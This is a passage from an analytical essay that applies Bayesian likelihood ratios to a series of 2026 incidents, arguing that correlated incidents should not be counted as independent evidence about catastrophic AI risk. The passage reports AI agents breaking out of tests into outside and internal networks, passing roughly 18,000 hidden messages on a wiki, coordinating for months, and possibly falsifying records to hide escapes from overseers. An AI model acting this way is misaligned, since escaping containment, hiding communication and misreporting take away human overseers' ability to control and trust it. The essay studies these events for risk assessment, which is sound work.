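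Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object to the whole table. In *At a glance*, they list among their essays one from 2024 called "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy". Nobody should write a law that depends on the difference between 3% and 6%, but rough numbers can still rule out some reactions. To go from 1% to 50% because of this incident, you would need a likelihood ratio of 99. You would have to think that careless companies with ordinary technology had at most about a 1% chance of producing such an incident, which is hard to believe after reading how OpenAI had set up its test. To stay at exactly 1%, you would have to think that 700 agents knowingly joining an attack was just as likely if AI is ordinary technology as if it isn't.

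### Why related incidents don't multiply

The break-in was one of several incidents. CBS News reports that OpenAI's agents also attacked OpenAI's own internal networks, which no outside group had publicly assessed. In the days after the break-in became public, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached outside networks during tests. Weeks later, a separate team of researchers found about 18,000 messages that OpenAI's agents had left on an obscure German wiki, starting in May. If each of four incidents had a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined ratio would be 81, enough to raise a credence from 1% to 45%.

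Counting each incident as separate evidence would be a mistake, just as it would be to count two inspectors' reports of one muddy seep twice. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* that, according to OpenAI executives, the agents had been working together for months before the attack. Much of what looks like a series of incidents may be a single behaviour that appeared in several places. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced such behaviour.

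Suppose there is one common cause, which is that companies train agents to pass tests by any available means and contain them badly. Suppose this cause has a 90% chance of being present if AI is heading for catastrophe, and a 30% chance if AI is an ordinary technology. When it is present, each round of testing has an 80% chance of producing an incident. When it is absent, the chance is 10%. The likelihood ratio for n incidents in n rounds is then

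(0.9 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.1ⁿ) / (0.3 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.7 × 0.1ⁿ).

| Incidents | Correct likelihood ratio | Ratio if you multiply them as independent | 20% should become | 20% becomes if you multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 2.9 | 5.5 | 42% | 58% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 31 | 43% | 88% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 5,200 | 43% | 99.9% |

The ratio never rises above 3, which is 90% divided by 30%, however many incidents there are. The incidents are evidence that the common cause is present, and after two or three we are already nearly sure of that. We can't learn from more incidents whether that cause leads to catastrophe.

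The incidents at Anthropic and Meta probably deserve a little extra weight, because different engineers trained those models. They don't deserve full weight, because the companies use similar methods and are all in a hurry. A new kind of evidence would count for more. For example, if agents still tried to deceive their supervisors when their tasks were possible and they were well contained, neither a broken test nor a careless company could explain the deception.

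### Why people can still disagree

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises one person's probability of catastrophe from 1% to 3% and another's from 20% to 43%. They saw the same evidence, agreed about its strength and updated by the same rule, but the gap between them grew from 19 percentage points to 40. The second person's odds of catastrophe are still about 25 times the first person's, as they were before the break-in.

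With enough evidence, the two people's probabilities would eventually converge. Five independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise the first person's probability to 71% and the second's to 98%. But the incidents of 2026 are too closely related to count as five independent pieces.

People also disagree about the ratio, because their general picture of the world affects how they interpret each new event. Someone who starts at 1% and always expected AI companies to be careless might use a ratio of 1.5 and end at 1.5%. Someone who starts at 20% and expected better of them might use 6 and end at 60%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, had already warned that it was hard to find a middle ground between their view and AI 2027, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast.

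The two people may agree on what to do before they agree on the probability. If a precaution is worth taking once the probability reaches 2%, the person who began at 1% would have turned it down before the break-in but should accept it now that their estimate is 3%. The person who began at 20% would have accepted it from the start.

The two sides could bring their credences closer by writing down what each expects to happen next. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, escapes should become rare once companies adopt the control methods that OpenAI neglected. If the AI Futures Project is right that control is not enough, more capable agents should keep finding ways around those methods. The companies would have to let outsiders count the escapes and give them better access than METR had. Otherwise, an agent that had learned to falsify its records well would look the same as one that had stopped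 trying to escape.
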